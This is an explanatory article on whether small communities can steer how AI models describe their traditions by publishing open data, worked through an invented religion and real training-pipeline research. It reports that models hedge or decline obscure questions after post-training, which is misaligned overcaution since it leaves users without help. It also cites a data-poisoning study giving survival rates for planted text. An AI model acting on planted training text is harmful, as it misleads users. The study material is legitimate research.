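# Can small communities steer how frontier AI models represent their traditions by publishing open data?

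## What would it mean for a community to steer a model?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, get most of their knowledge from published text, much of it on the web. There are millions of pages about Easter and Ramadan, but perhaps a few hundred about a small religion, a minority language or a regional craft, and those are often written by outsiders. When members of a small community ask a chatbot about their tradition (the beliefs, practices, texts and history that the community regards as its own), the answer may be wrong, thin or phrased in terms they would never use.

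One way a community can try to steer a model is seeding, which means putting text online with the aim that future models will learn from it. Seeding requires little technical skill and no permission from an AI company. An open licence, which lets anyone copy and reuse the text, removes one legal reason for a developer to leave it out. Steering a model this way falls well short of controlling it, because the community only supplies the text and the developer's training process determines how it affects the model.

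### An invented example

A hypothetical religious tradition, the Velarin, has 40,000 adherents, most of them in one river valley. Travel writers, a few anthropologists and members of a larger neighbouring church wrote most of the roughly 300 web pages that discuss it. The Velarin council now plans to release 2,000 documents under an open licence: sermons, a catechism, interviews with elders, parish registers and a history of the valley. The council is worried about three things a model might get wrong.

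- **A date.** The registers show that the first congregation met in 1874. Most web pages give 1891, the year in which a travelling clergyman first described the Velarin in print.
- **A ritual's meaning.** Every autumn, Velarin families wash their doorsteps with salt water. Outsiders' pages explain this as a charm against evil spirits. Adherents understand it as the cancelling of debts and grudges between neighbours.
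- **A contested label.** Most pages call the Velarin a sect of the neighbouring church. The Velarin regard themselves as a separate religion. The church disagrees, and some scholars side with the church.

The registers establish the date. Adherents have special authority on what the washing means to them, but an anthropologist with old field notes could still be right that their great-grandparents feared spirits. The Velarin are one party to the dispute over the label, so a model that adopted their position would be taking sides.

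### From a published page to an answer

The first step is crawling. A crawler is a program that follows links across the web and saves copies of what it finds. Developers either run their own or use public collections such as Common Crawl's. A crawler can easily miss a page that no other site links to, or one behind a login. If the Velarin registers go online as photographs, there may be no machine-readable text to save. Developers then filter the crawled pages for quality, remove duplicates and decide how heavily each source should count.

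The text that remains goes into pretraining, the first and longest stage of training. The model predicts each next token (a word or a piece of one) in a very large corpus. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make that text slightly more probable. The weights come to encode facts as a by-product. Recall is a model's ability to state a fact from its weights without looking it up.

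Models learn rare facts poorly through this process. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026), a survey written at Google, explains why. The expected adjustment in favour of a fact *f* is proportional to *p(f)*, its probability in the corpus. Suppose the Velarin documents average 1,000 tokens, making the whole release 2 million tokens. In a corpus of 10 trillion tokens, that is one token in five million, and only a few of the documents will mention 1874. Adjustments this infrequent are erratic, and later adjustments for more common material often overwrite them.

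Models also tend towards generic answers, because pretraining rewards probable text, whether or not it is true. A model can often do better on a rare fact by predicting what is usual in similar cases. The survey gives the example of a person born in eighteenth-century France, whom a model may describe as a peasant because most people there were peasants. Similarly, if most writing about salt in village customs mentions spirits, a model that has learned little about the Velarin would tend to include spirits in its account of their doorstep ritual, even if no page about the Velarin mentions them. Errors about small traditions should therefore lean towards the stereotype, and some will have no source that the community could find and correct.

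The name itself causes problems because tokenisers, the programs that cut text into tokens, keep common English words whole but break rare names into fragments that also appear in unrelated words. But Badhe and colleagues cite work in which larger models lost less of this rare knowledge, so a failure in a small or old model is weak evidence about a large new one.

Post-training turns a pretrained model into an assistant with set manners and rules. Developers typically have people or other models rate sample answers, then train the model towards the answers that score well. According to Badhe and colleagues, the data behind these ratings are small and lean heavily towards common subjects, so the model learns to hedge or decline when a question is obscure, or settles into a bland style that leaves out unusual details. A model may therefore have 1874 in its weights and still answer that the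 Velarin arose "in the late nineteenth century". The survey also describes a loss during text generation, when the software that picks each token discards improbable candidates, sometimes including the correct one. That loss is probably modest for the Velarin, because if 1874 were improbable enough to be discarded, the model would nearly always have chosen 1891 anyway.

Retrieval means looking up documents while answering, for example by web search. It can bypass everything above: a page that the council publishes on Monday could shape an answer on Tuesday, with no training. The page has influence only as long as the chatbot searches, finds it and relies on it. Text learned in pretraining can shape answers even when the model looks nothing up, but only after a new model has been trained on it.

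### Three separate aims

A community may want a model to be able to identify its tradition, to describe it correctly, or to describe it in the community's own terms. These goals are easy to confuse, and a community council that confuses them may misjudge how its documents have affected the model.

Knowing that the Velarin exist is the most basic of the three. A model that lacks this knowledge seldom indicates this. Badhe and colleagues report that models asked about rare subjects often produce fluent false statements and often merge the histories of distinct indigenous peoples. In one test they describe, models ranked American holidays accurately but did substantially worse on important events in regions with less online presence, such as Sub-Saharan Africa and Southeast Asia. Almost any text about the Velarin would help here, including text by outsiders.

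Correct description needs more than that. A model could have learned from all 300 existing pages and still answer 1891 every time, because most of them give that date. More exposure to the same pages would only reinforce the error. The council's documents would have to outweigh those pages or lead the model to treat 1891 as the date of the clergyman's book. Anyone can measure progress by asking the question a hundred times and counting the answers that match the register.

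The third aim concerns framing, which is how a model presents a subject, including whose terms it uses, what it puts first, and what it treats as settled or disputed. An answer can contain no false statements and still open with the neighbouring church's opinion, use "sect" throughout and mention the Velarin view only in a closing clause. Whether that is a bad answer can't be settled by checking it against a register, since adherents, the church's clergy and a scholar of religion would each judge it differently.

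Larger faiths have begun to measure framing in the models people use. In May 2026, researchers from Baylor, Brigham Young, Notre Dame and Yeshiva universities surveyed 1,125 American adults and collected 11,250 ratings of whether religion should come up in answers to ethical and personal questions, according to Axios' *AI stumbles on questions of faith* (2026). Most people expected religious perspectives on the ethical questions. Nearly all of the 14 models tested gave none, according to Baylor University's *Baylor Joins Multi-University Consortium to Launch First Cross-Faith AI Benchmark*. Models brought in religion more readily for abstract questions about death or meaning than for grief, marriage or addiction, the Catholic Times reported. The researchers wanted models to recognise when religion was relevant without assuming that the user wanted it or including it in every answer. They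 did not interpret the results as anti-religious bias. Newer models have since replaced those tested, but the example shows how an answer can frame a subject purely by omission.

In a companion study, researchers asked 20 models whether a user should convert from one faith to another. The models tended to support joining the Catholic, Bahá'í and Sikh religions and to discourage leaving them, the Catholic Times reported. Giving advice on conversion is different from describing a religion, but the result is still interesting for a small community. The size of the religion does not explain the preference, since Catholics outnumber Bahá'ís by more than a hundred to one.

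### How many people ask

In October 2026 OpenAI published an analysis of what people ask ChatGPT about religion. It counted about 70 million such requests a week, according to The Christian Post's *ChatGPT gets 70M requests about religion weekly* (2026). Over the year to September 2026, 45% of them were about Islam, 34% Christianity, 4% Hinduism, 2% Judaism and 1% Buddhism. About 22 million requests a week were about studying religious texts, 16 million were about practices and holidays, and a similar number were about beliefs, meaning and spiritual guidance.

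Requests about Islam rose around Ramadan and Eid al-Adha, and requests about Christianity rose around Easter, which suggests that many of the people asking were observing the festivals. Christian Today's *Half of Christian questions on ChatGPT are attempts to understand the Bible* cautions that others may have been reading about someone else's religion. For a group as small as the Velarin, these outsiders may matter more than adherents do, because an adherent can ask an elder, while a schoolteacher or journalist two countries away may never meet one and will have little to check the chatbot's answer against.

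The five named faiths account for 86% of the requests, leaving 14%, or nearly 10 million a week, for every other tradition and for questions about no particular faith. In *OpenAI's Religion Report But No Breakdown for Pagan Requests*, published by the Pagan news site The Wild Hunt, Tejeda y Moreno (2026) asked how OpenAI recognises and counts requests about the practices of minority faiths such as modern Paganism and Witchcraft. The question is fair, though he has a stake in the answer as an officer of the Covenant of the Goddess, an organisation of Witches and Pagans. A request about a full-moon rite could plausibly count as religion, as folklore or as neither. A question about the Velarin could be counted under Christianity if the classifier had learned the disputed label "sect", and the label would then have affected the statistics too.

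These figures show that people already use chatbots for help that depends on published text, though they don't measure how good the answers were. Nearly half of the messages about Christianity concerned Bible passages, and a model can draw on many published commentaries to answer those. It can't give comparable help with an unpublished Velarin sermon kept in a cupboard. The Christian Post reported that OpenAI's researchers wrote that AI "is not — and should not become — an arbiter of religious truth". That role is harder to avoid when a model's answer is the only account of a tradition that most readers will see.

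Waiting also has drawbacks, because outsiders keep publishing. The Wild Hunt's *Study Reports AI-Generated Books Flood Witchcraft and Religious Publishing* describes one way the amount of text about a small tradition can grow without practitioners writing any of it. Some communities may still prefer to keep their distance. The same article covers a statement by the Covenant of the Goddess that raised concerns about AI in spiritual practice and its effects on lived experience, community and the environment. Others may prefer to complain directly, and they have some opportunities to do so. In slides from the G20 Interfaith Forum (2026), for example, faith groups were invited to list what AI gets wrong about them and what they would change.

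### Why the effect is hard to trace

Suppose the council releases its documents in January, and a model that comes out the following winter gives the date as 1874. The documents may have been in its training data. An encyclopedia editor may instead have read them and corrected an article that was in the training data. The council would welcome that, but it is a different mechanism. The chatbot may have run a web search. Or the new model may be larger and have retained the date from an old page when its predecessor did not. Outsiders cannot easily tell these cases apart, because the developers of frontier models (the most capable ones, from companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google) do not publish their training data.

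The Gospel Coalition, an evangelical network, ran into this problem when it put religious questions to seven AI platforms in 2025. In its *AI Christian Benchmark*, two platforms broadly guided readers towards Christianity, three guided them away, and two gave roughly equal space to different faiths. The testers assumed that the platforms had similar training data, and surmised that the companies' alignment teams, who work on post-training, had caused the differences. They may be right, but no outsider could check that assumption, and there were other possible explanations. One of the two Christian-leaning platforms, Perplexity, is an answer engine built around web search. The other was a DeepSeek model with only eight billion parameters, much smaller than the commercial systems in the same table.

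A clean test would train two models that differ only in whether their corpus includes the 2,000 documents, then compare their answers. Outside researchers cannot do this with a frontier model, but they can with smaller open models, whose data and training recipes are public. Most of the causal evidence on seeding comes from those models. It is hard to say whether these results understate or overstate the effect in a frontier model. Larger models retain rare facts better, which could make the effect stronger. But frontier corpora are also bigger, which dilutes the documents, and frontier developers may filter more strictly and post-train more heavily, which could make it weaker.

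## Which published texts reach the model, and does the source matter?

Most of the text that crawlers collect never reaches a model. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit laboratory that publishes its training data along with its models, has documented the losses in unusual detail. *Olmo 3* (2025), its report on models with 7 and 32 billion parameters, gives the number of web documents left after each step in building their training corpus, Dolma 3. The last column below is a guess at how much the Velarin would lose in the same steps.

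| Step | Web documents left (billions) | Likely Velarin losses |
|---|---|---|
| 104 Common Crawl collections, up to December 2024 | 252.6 | Pages that the crawler never reached |
| Rule-based and language filters | 38.8 | Litanies, very short notices, interviews in dialect |
| Removal of exact copies | 12.8 | Mirror copies |
| Removal of near copies | 9.8 | Reposts with a new header or footer |
| Removal of repeated passages | 9.7 | A blessing that opens every sermon |
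| Selection for the training mix | at most 3.15 | Pages with low quality scores |

The totals understate any one page's chance of inclusion. Common Crawl saves many pages repeatedly, so the drop from 38.8 to 12.8 billion mostly removed duplicates. About 15% of documents passed the rule-based and language filters, and at most a third of the deduplicated pool went into the mix. Multiplying those rates gives an average distinct page about a one-in-twenty chance. That average includes spam, online shops and pages in every language other than English, so a well-written English page about the Velarin should have a better chance.

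### Crawling and extraction

Parts of a tradition are lost before any crawler can collect them because nobody has written them down. Aeon's *Holes in the web* describes how Dharan Ashok, an architect who works to revive natural building techniques in India, missed the chance to learn how to make one kind of limestone-based brick when the last artisan who knew the method died. For the Velarin, recording the elders probably matters more than any later choice about file formats.

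Website owners can turn crawlers away with robots.txt, a file that lists which pages automated visitors may fetch, or by limiting how many requests each visitor can make. The council might do this by accident if its web host blocks bots by default. The publication date also matters because Dolma 3 contains no web page crawled after 31 December 2024, although the models came out in late 2025. Its separate copy of Wikipedia dates from March 2023. Documents published in January 2025 could have reached only a later generation of models.

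A program then extracts the readable text from each saved page and discards menus, footers and other page elements. It can keep some of these by mistake or discard text that matters. It may drop a catechism laid out in collapsible boxes, for example, because the boxes resemble a navigation menu. If an archive viewer loads each transcript only when a visitor clicks, the saved page may contain no transcripts to extract. Plain pages that contain the full text are safest.

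Ai2 processes PDFs separately and keeps a larger share of them than of web pages. Its own crawler, which concentrated on academic sites and paper repositories, found 238 million distinct PDFs. Ai2 used a text-recognition model to read the pages, so even a scan can yield text. Up to 84 million of the PDFs, about 35%, reached the training mix. The share is higher partly because the crawler focused on paper repositories, which hold less junk than the open web. A history of the valley deposited with a university library could therefore be much more likely to reach the training mix than the same history on the council's website.

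Ai2's filters would probably still remove the parish registers. Ai2 removed PDFs that were more than 30% tables or more than 20% numbers, which describes most registers. It also used two language models to find documents that link biographical details to named individuals, and kept those documents only if they were of a type meant for the public. Baptism records could easily fail that test. The best evidence for the 1874 date is therefore among the documents least likely to be included, so the council needs to state the date in ordinary prose elsewhere.

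### Rules, languages and dialects

Ai2's rules for web pages remove documents that are too short or too long, contain too many symbols, or repeat themselves heavily. These crude rules take little compute and remove a lot of spam, but they also remove some forms of religious text. A litany in which the congregation gives the same response forty times statistically resembles a page stuffed with keywords. Adding an explanation of when and why people recite it would lower the proportion of repeated text and give the model information about the litany's meaning.

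Next, a small classifier predicts each page's language, and Ai2 keeps only the English pages. *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025) describes a similar English filter for its eight-terabyte corpus of public-domain and openly licensed text. Developers of multilingual models keep more languages, but Common Crawl contains little text in some of them. According to Aeon, it is 44% English, 0.2% Hindi and 0.04% Tamil, although Tamil has more than 86 million speakers.

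Another problem is that the classifiers often misidentify small languages and dialects. According to *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026), unreliable language identification effectively filters out minority dialects and languages with little digital text. If Velarin elders mix English with valley dialect, a transcript of their exact words could fail an English filter without being recognized as any other language. The council could publish a standard English translation alongside each transcript. That would help the content survive, but the corpus would lose the elders' own way of speaking.

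### Copies and near copies

Deduplication removes identical or nearly identical documents. Exact copies are easy to find. To find near copies, a program breaks each document into short overlapping runs of words and measures how many runs two documents share. The usual measure, Jaccard similarity, is

*J* = (runs found in both documents) ÷ (distinct runs found in either).

The sentence "Every autumn Velarin families wash their doorsteps with salt water to cancel old debts" has 14 words and therefore 12 runs of three words. Changing "debts" to "grudges" alters only the last run, so the two versions share 11 runs out of 13 and *J* is about 0.85. The company Hugging Face set the matching for FineWeb, its large open web corpus, to catch pairs that are at least 75% similar, and Ai2 used the same setting for PDFs. At that threshold, the two versions count as duplicates and only one stays. Changing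 "wash" to "rinse" instead alters three runs, because the word is in the middle of the sentence. The versions then share 9 runs out of 15, *J* falls to 0.6, and both stay.

A single word matters much less in a long document. An editor would have to change about 48 scattered words in a 1,000-word sermon to bring *J* below 0.75. The edited copy would then pass the filter alongside the original, but it might teach the model very little that the original did not.

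Comparing every pair among billions of documents would take far too long, so pipelines use a shortcut called MinHash. The program puts all possible runs in a random order and notes which of a document's runs comes first. Two documents give the same answer with probability *J*. Repeating this with many random orders produces a short fingerprint for each document. The program divides the fingerprint into groups and flags two documents if they agree on every entry in at least one group. With 14 groups of eight entries, for example, the chance of flagging a pair is

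1 − (1 − *J*⁸)¹⁴.

That comes to 5% when *J* is 0.5, 77% when it is 0.75 and about 99% when it is 0.85. There is no sharp cutoff, so some near copies are missed by chance.

For web pages, Ai2 also calculated the actual overlap within each flagged cluster, then kept the copy that Common Crawl had saved most recently. If a travel site reposts the council's history under a new heading, the travel site's copy may be the one kept, and the model would then receive the council's words without its web address. The rule can also help the council, because a lightly corrected page will usually replace its older version.

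A last pass searches within documents for passages of at least 500 bytes, roughly 85 words of English, that recur across the corpus. It deletes the repeats but keeps at least one copy. The Velarin blessing would remain in one or a few sermons and be removed from the rest, which is a minor loss. A standard paragraph explaining who the Velarin are, pasted at the end of all 2,000 documents, would also remain in only one or a few.

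### What counts as quality

A quality filter is a rule or classifier that decides which crawled pages a developer keeps. A classifier learns from examples of good and ordinary text, so the choice of examples largely determines what counts as good. Older filters often used Wikipedia as their model of good writing. FineWeb-Edu is a version of FineWeb filtered using a language model's ratings of educational value, according to *Data Caricatures* (2025), a study of African American Language in training corpora. Ai2 took its good examples from three collections of exchanges with AI assistants and from ELI5, a set of questions and answers from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations.

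These definitions would rank the Velarin documents differently. A filter modelled on Wikipedia should favour the history of the valley, while Ai2's filter should favour the catechism, which consists of questions with plain answers. Sermons full of allusions might score poorly with either filter, and an elder's wandering recollections probably would, even if they contain the best recorded account of the salt-water ritual.

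In 2022 Gururangan and colleagues found that quality filters trained on Wikipedia and on pages linked from Reddit tended to favour text from wealthy, educated, urban areas. In 2024 Lucy and colleagues found that quality filters often systematically exclude particular communities and subjects. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* treats both results as evidence of a continuing problem. The exact biases will have changed as developers adopted new examples of good text, but people who already write like the examples will still score better.

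*What Are They Filtering Out* (2025) compared several strategies for filtering out harmful text and found that both rule-based and classifier-based filters affected mentions of women the most. Quality filters left most toxic text in place. The study concerns gender and offers little direct evidence about small traditions, but it shows that filtering can affect some groups more than others.

Filtering does improve models on average, and Ai2's design reduces one likely bias. It sorts pages into 24 topics, then ranks them by quality within each topic, so a sermon does not have to outscore programming tutorials. *The Common Pile v0.1* filters web text even more leniently, with an extremely low quality threshold meant only to remove noise. An openly licensed Velarin page would face a less strict filter there than in most corpora, although frontier developers may not use that collection.

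### Mixture weights and passes

Developers give some sources of surviving documents more weight than others. A source's mixture weight is its share of the training tokens. In Dolma 3's pretraining mix, web pages supply 76% of the tokens, PDFs 14% and code 7%. Wikipedia and its sister project Wikibooks together supply 0.04%.

Ai2 chose the proportions by experiment. It trained many tiny models, each on a different mixture, and measured how well they predicted the answers to a set of benchmark questions. It then fitted equations to the results and picked the mixture with the best predicted score. *Olmo 3* explains that the benchmarks prioritised science, medicine, mathematics and code. The winning mixture gave much more weight to science and software. Nothing in the procedure rewarded knowledge of minority religions. A developer could change that by adding suitable questions to the benchmarks,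 which might help the Velarin more than another thousand documents would.

Quality scores then determine how often a page appears. In one of Ai2's illustrations, the bottom 40% of pages are dropped and the top 5% appear seven times each. Ai2 allowed at most seven copies of any web page. The model goes through the finished mix about once, so nearly all repetition comes from these deliberate copies. Twenty excellent Velarin pages that appear seven times each would add 140 pages to the mix, while a hundred passable pages that appear once each would add only 100.

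Ai2 can also reuse the best pages in midtraining, a shorter stage that trains on a smaller and more selective mixture. The chance is slim, since that mixture draws 22.4 billion tokens from an eligible web pool of 1.3 trillion. It is harder for a release to be included as a named source. Ai2 considers a source for pretraining only if it has enough text to affect the model's capabilities, and keeps valuable small sources for midtraining. Even the smallest contribution from a midtraining source was 159 million tokens, about 80 times the whole Velarin release. Unless someone adds the release to a larger collection, it can reach the model only as ordinary web pages and PDFs.

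### How many of the 2,000 would get through?

The Dolma 3 totals come from counting documents. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) instead followed specific pieces of text through a simulated pipeline of the same kind. They were studying data poisoning, in which someone plants text to make a model misbehave, but a filter that doesn't assess motives treats honest text in much the same way.

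Graf and colleagues tested third-party text, meaning text on a web page that comes from someone other than the site's owner. About 72% of it survived extraction. Of the pages that carried it, 28.8% passed the rule-based filters, 40.4% of those passed the English filter, and 47.1% of the remainder passed the quality filter, so 5.5% passed all three. The rate for ordinary text of the same kind was 7.2%, a difference that Graf and colleagues did not consider significant. Only 3.4% of the web pages they sampled carried third-party text, so the estimate for the whole chain, including extraction and filtering, was 0.13%.

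That last figure matters little to a community that publishes on its own site, because the community doesn't depend on anyone else's page. The filter rates are more useful. At 7.2%, 144 of the 2,000 Velarin documents would get through. If all of them were in clear English, the language filter should remove almost none, and the other two filters would let through about 14%, or 270 documents. Both figures assume that Velarin pages are similar in quality to the sampled pages, which came from the general web. Careful prose could do much better, while registers and dialect transcripts would probably do worse. Several hundred documents getting through seems a reasonable guess for a council that prepares its pages well, and a few dozen for one that uploads whatever it has.

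Developers increasingly use models to rewrite web text before training, and content can be lost at this step too. Graf and colleagues also tested this and found that roughly two-thirds of the claims they had written in natural prose kept their meaning after rewriting, while artificial strings did not. A clear sentence dating the first congregation to 1874 would therefore have a fair chance of keeping its meaning, even if the wording changed.

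### Do models learn more from sources that look reliable?

A page's source may still matter once the page is in the corpus. In the controlled experiments of *Physics of Language Models* (2024), Allen-Zhu and Li trained models on biographies of invented people and measured how much of that knowledge the weights could store. Adding seven parts junk to each part useful text cut the capacity for useful knowledge by a factor of 20, a result that *It's All Training* (2026) cites as a reason to train on curated text. The loss shrank considerably when Allen-Zhu and Li put a source label, such as a website's domain name, at the start of every useful document. They didn't tell the models which label marked the useful text, so the models had to learn this from the data.

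Gao and colleagues tried labels on real web text in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025). They placed each page's web address before its text for the first 90% of training, then left the addresses off for the final 10% so that the finished model would work without them. A model with 1.6 billion parameters performed as well as one trained normally on 50% more data. Putting an address before a prompt also gave users some control over the finished model. Using wikipedia.org reduced harmful output, and an invented address that sounded like a quiz site improved answers to general-knowledge questions. The invented address worked because the model had learned to associate certain kinds of address with certain kinds of text.

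Learning better from labelled text differs from trusting one source over another. *Implicit Meta-Learning May Lead Language Models to Trust More Reliable Sources* (Krasheninnikov et al., 2024) came closer to testing trust. The researchers further trained language models on definitions that linked made-up names to famous people. One random tag marked definitions that agreed with question-and-answer pairs elsewhere in the training data, and another marked definitions that contradicted them. The researchers then supplied new definitions with the same tags but no questions to confirm or refute them. When tested, the models relied more on the new definitions with the reliable tag.

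In the experiment, a source counted as reliable if it agreed with the rest of the training data. The Velarin council's website contradicts most existing pages on the date, the ritual and the label. If large models learn to weigh sources in a similar way, they might give the council's pages less weight on exactly the points it wants to correct. The council could first build a record of agreement by publishing accurate pages on matters that independent sources confirm, such as the valley's geography and public history. Whether that would help is speculative, because the experiment identified sources by short artificial tags, while a model trained on bare web text has to infer the source from the writing itself.

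Deduplication may also keep a reposted copy of a page, and a source label on that copy would name the reposter. Developers of frontier models do not say whether they use source labels. The evidence makes it plausible that a university repository lends credibility to a Velarin document beyond improving its chance of being included in the training data, but nobody has shown this for a frontier model.

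### Reference texts as raw material

A stronger reason to care about sources is that developers now use some of them to generate much larger corpora. *It's All Training*, from the French company Pleias and several universities, describes SYNTH, a corpus of almost 80 billion tokens that models generated from 58,698 Wikipedia articles and a few thousand other documents. The Wikipedia articles contain about 80 million tokens. For each segment of an article, one model writes a hundred varied questions, and another answers them with reasoning, using the segment and a related passage from elsewhere in the collection.

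The approach works well for small models. Pleias trained three otherwise identical models with 600 million parameters, one on SYNTH, one on English Wikipedia and one on educational PDFs. The SYNTH model scored 16 to 17 points higher than the others on multiple-choice tests and 11 to 14 points higher on open-ended ones, even after the others had extra training in answering questions. The SYNTH model did noticeably worse than web-trained competitors on some tests of broad web knowledge, including one on geography. *It's All Training* attributes this to the limited set of starting articles.

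Most of the articles in this corpus came from Wikipedia's list of 50,000 "vital" articles, which volunteer editors rank by general importance. The corpus includes every section of the top 10,000 but only the opening summary of the other 40,000. An article on a faith with 40,000 adherents would be unlikely to make the list, and unlisted articles are left out regardless of their quality.

The Velarin might appear only where a listed article mentions them. Suppose the neighbouring church has an article in the lower group, and its summary includes the phrase "and several sects, such as the Velarin". The detailed history further down the page would never enter the corpus, while the models would build questions and answers around the summary, including the disputed label "sect". One clause in somebody else's article could affect how a model describes the Velarin more than everything the council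 had published. If no listed article mentions the Velarin, a model trained on SYNTH may at least answer that it has no information about them instead of inventing a ritual, because a fifth of SYNTH's questions have a refusal, correction or hedge as the right response.

Many developers, including Ai2, now add rebuilt reference material to a broader training mixture, though few are likely to abandon web text altogether. Wikipedia and Wikibooks contribute 2.5 billion tokens to Dolma 3's pretraining mix. In midtraining, Ai2 adds 3 billion tokens of questions and answers that a model wrote from Wikipedia passages, which make up 3% of that much smaller mixture. A sentence in Wikipedia can therefore influence the weights several times, including in the question-and-answer form that chatbot users will later use. *It's All Training* also cites work by Lin and colleagues, who trained an 8-billion-parameter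 model on a trillion tokens of study material derived from Wikipedia. The model beat much larger ones at answering factual questions from memory.

A sound Wikipedia article may help the council more than hundreds of pages on its own site. The council cannot simply write the article it wants, because Wikipedia expects independent published sources and members of the neighbouring church can edit too. The council's open documents can still help by giving editors something to cite.

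### The Greenlandic Wikipedia

Relying on reference texts is dangerous when the texts are bad. Greenlandic has roughly 60,000 speakers, and its Wikipedia edition, started around 2003, had about 1,500 articles two decades later. Kenneth Wehr, a German who had studied the language, took over managing the edition and promptly deleted almost everything. MIT Technology Review opened a September 2025 article with his story and called the edition's apparent success "a mirage".

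People who did not speak Greenlandic had produced much of the text with machine translators. According to Eurac Research's *Greenland*, many pages looked plausible to outsiders, but Greenlandic speakers found them unreadable or wrong. One entry gave Canada a population of 41. The contributors may well have meant to help by adding pages to an edition that looked neglected, but it had too few fluent editors to notice what was happening.

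On 12 September 2025 a member of Wikimedia's language committee accepted a proposal to close the Greenlandic edition. Meta-Wiki's *Closure of Greenlandic Wikipedia* (2025) gives the reasons. Only one or two Greenlandic users had contributed in twenty years, and most articles were short or unintelligible. Newer AI tools had continued to add nonsense, which a single active administrator had to find and delete. The committee member also noted that attitudes towards the project in Greenland seemed negative. Any remaining content would move to an incubator, where volunteers could use it if a community ever formed.

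Greenlandic is an extreme case, but other small Wikipedias have similar problems. Volunteers on four African-language editions estimated that 40% to 60% of their articles were uncorrected machine translations, according to MIT Technology Review's *How AI and Wikipedia have sent vulnerable languages into a doom spiral*. The magazine's audit of the edition in Inuktitut, a related language of Canada, found machine-translated passages in more than two-thirds of the pages longer than several sentences. Models trained on such pages translate badly, and people then use those models to write more pages. This loop should be stronger for languages with fewer other sources. A German team reported in 2022 that Wikipedia was the only easily accessible online source of text for 27 languages.

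How much harm this has already done to particular models is unclear. MIT Technology Review acknowledges that good data are scarce, and the linguists it interviewed mostly infer the harm from how the systems learn. Their reasoning is hard to fault, since, as the computer scientist Kevin Scannell told the magazine, these models learn without a grammar book or dictionary. English-only pipelines such as Dolma 3's would discard both the faulty pages and good Greenlandic text.

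The case also matters for the Velarin council's own release. With 2,000 documents and few volunteers, the council might be tempted to have a chatbot summarise the sermons or translate the elders' interviews, then publish the results unchecked. If the chatbot has already learned the outsiders' explanation that the salt water keeps away evil spirits, some of it will end up in the summaries. The Velarin's own website would then supply that explanation to later models. Publishing forty translations that an elder has read and corrected would be safer than publishing four hundred unchecked ones.

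## How many documents does a model need before it recalls a niche fact?

Suppose several hundred Velarin documents get through a developer's filters, and thirty of them date the first congregation to 1874. Whether the finished model can give that date depends mostly on the model's size and how much other text it trains on, neither of which the council controls. Thirty mentions would probably be too few for a model with a few billion parameters (weights), but they might be enough for one with hundreds of billions.

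No experiment has found a number that holds for every model, but several have measured how recall changes with the number of exposures. An exposure is one time the model is trained on text containing a given fact, in any wording. If a developer includes a good page seven times in training, each fact on it gets at least seven exposures.

### Counting relevant documents

Some of the earliest large-scale evidence comes from trivia questions such as "In what city was the poet Dante born?" In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) searched the training data of several model families for documents that mention both the subject of the question and the answer, here Dante and Florence. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25% of questions correctly when there were around 10 such documents and more than 55% when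 there were around 10,000. Accuracy therefore rose by an average of about 10 percentage points with each tenfold increase in documents.

People who were given the relevant text did best on questions about rare subjects, which suggests that these questions are not inherently harder. The researchers also trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model twice, the second time without the documents relevant to a sample of questions. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that originally had many relevant documents. It hardly changed on questions that had few, because the first model had not learned those answers either.

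Documents about the right subject did not help much if they left out the answer. When fewer than five documents mentioned the subject and answer together, the number that mentioned only one of the two did not predict accuracy. A model trained on two thousand documents about the Velarin could therefore still fail to recall the founding date if only three of them state it. Counting joint mentions also overstates how many documents support a fact. In a sample that Kandpal and colleagues checked by hand, only a third of the documents that mentioned both subject and answer contained enough information to answer the question.

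The study also forecast how large a model would need to be to match people on questions about rare facts, giving one quadrillion parameters in one place and one quintillion in another. Even the smaller figure is more than 5,000 times the size of the largest model tested, so both are better evidence of how poorly 2022 models handled rare facts than of how large later models would need to be.

### A formula for model size and topic frequency

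The broadest recent study, *Predictable Confabulations* (Smith, Shock and colleagues, 2026), tested 38 models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. The researchers asked each model to list ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics without looking anything up. The topics ranged from energy, with 8.6 million scholarly works in the OpenAlex catalogue, to school dropout prevention in rural areas, with 32. SourceVerify, an automated service, then checked 8,913 references against library and citation databases. Each model received a score between 0 and 1 for each topic, combining the accuracy and relevance of its references.

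One of the researchers co-founded SourceVerify, so the other four compared its verdicts with human ratings. They matched 94.4% of the time. Every mismatch involved a real paper that the service had failed to confirm, and it never accepted an invented reference as genuine.

The researchers fitted a formula to 3,661 references from 16 of the models. These were dense models, meaning that all of their parameters take part in every prediction, and had between 1 billion and 405 billion parameters. The formula is

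quality = σ(1.48 log₁₀ *P* + 0.46 log₁₀ *S* − 5.19),

where *P* is the number of parameters in billions, *S* is the number of scholarly works on the topic, and σ(*z*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*)) is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a score between 0 and 1.

For a model with 405 billion parameters and a topic with 32 works, the first term is 3.86 and the second is 0.69. The sum in brackets is −0.64, which gives a score of about 0.35. The same calculation gives the other values below.

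| Parameters | 32 works | 320 works | 3,200 works | 320,000 works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.21 |
| 70 billion | 0.15 | 0.21 | 0.30 | 0.52 |
| 405 billion | 0.35 | 0.46 | 0.57 | 0.77 |

For the largest model, each of the first two tenfold increases in the literature adds about 0.11 to the score, close to the 10 percentage points in the BLOOM results. The tasks are so different that this agreement may be a coincidence. The score reaches 0.5 when the sum in brackets is zero, which takes about 780 works for a model with 405 billion parameters and about 220,000 for one with 70 billion.

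Model size affects the score much more than the amount of literature does. Doubling the number of parameters improves the score about as much as multiplying the number of works by nine. The formula predicts a better score for the 405-billion-parameter model on a topic with 32 works than for the 8-billion-parameter model on a topic with 320,000.

Smith and colleagues explain this in terms of interference. A model stores more facts than it has separate directions to represent them in, so the facts overlap, and retrieving one also picks up faint traces of others. With *N* directions, the typical overlap between two unrelated facts is about 1/√*N*, so a larger model has less of this noise. A fact that appears often in training leaves a stronger signal, and the model recalls it when the signal exceeds the noise. The researchers offer this account to motivate the formula and do not claim to derive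 it this way.

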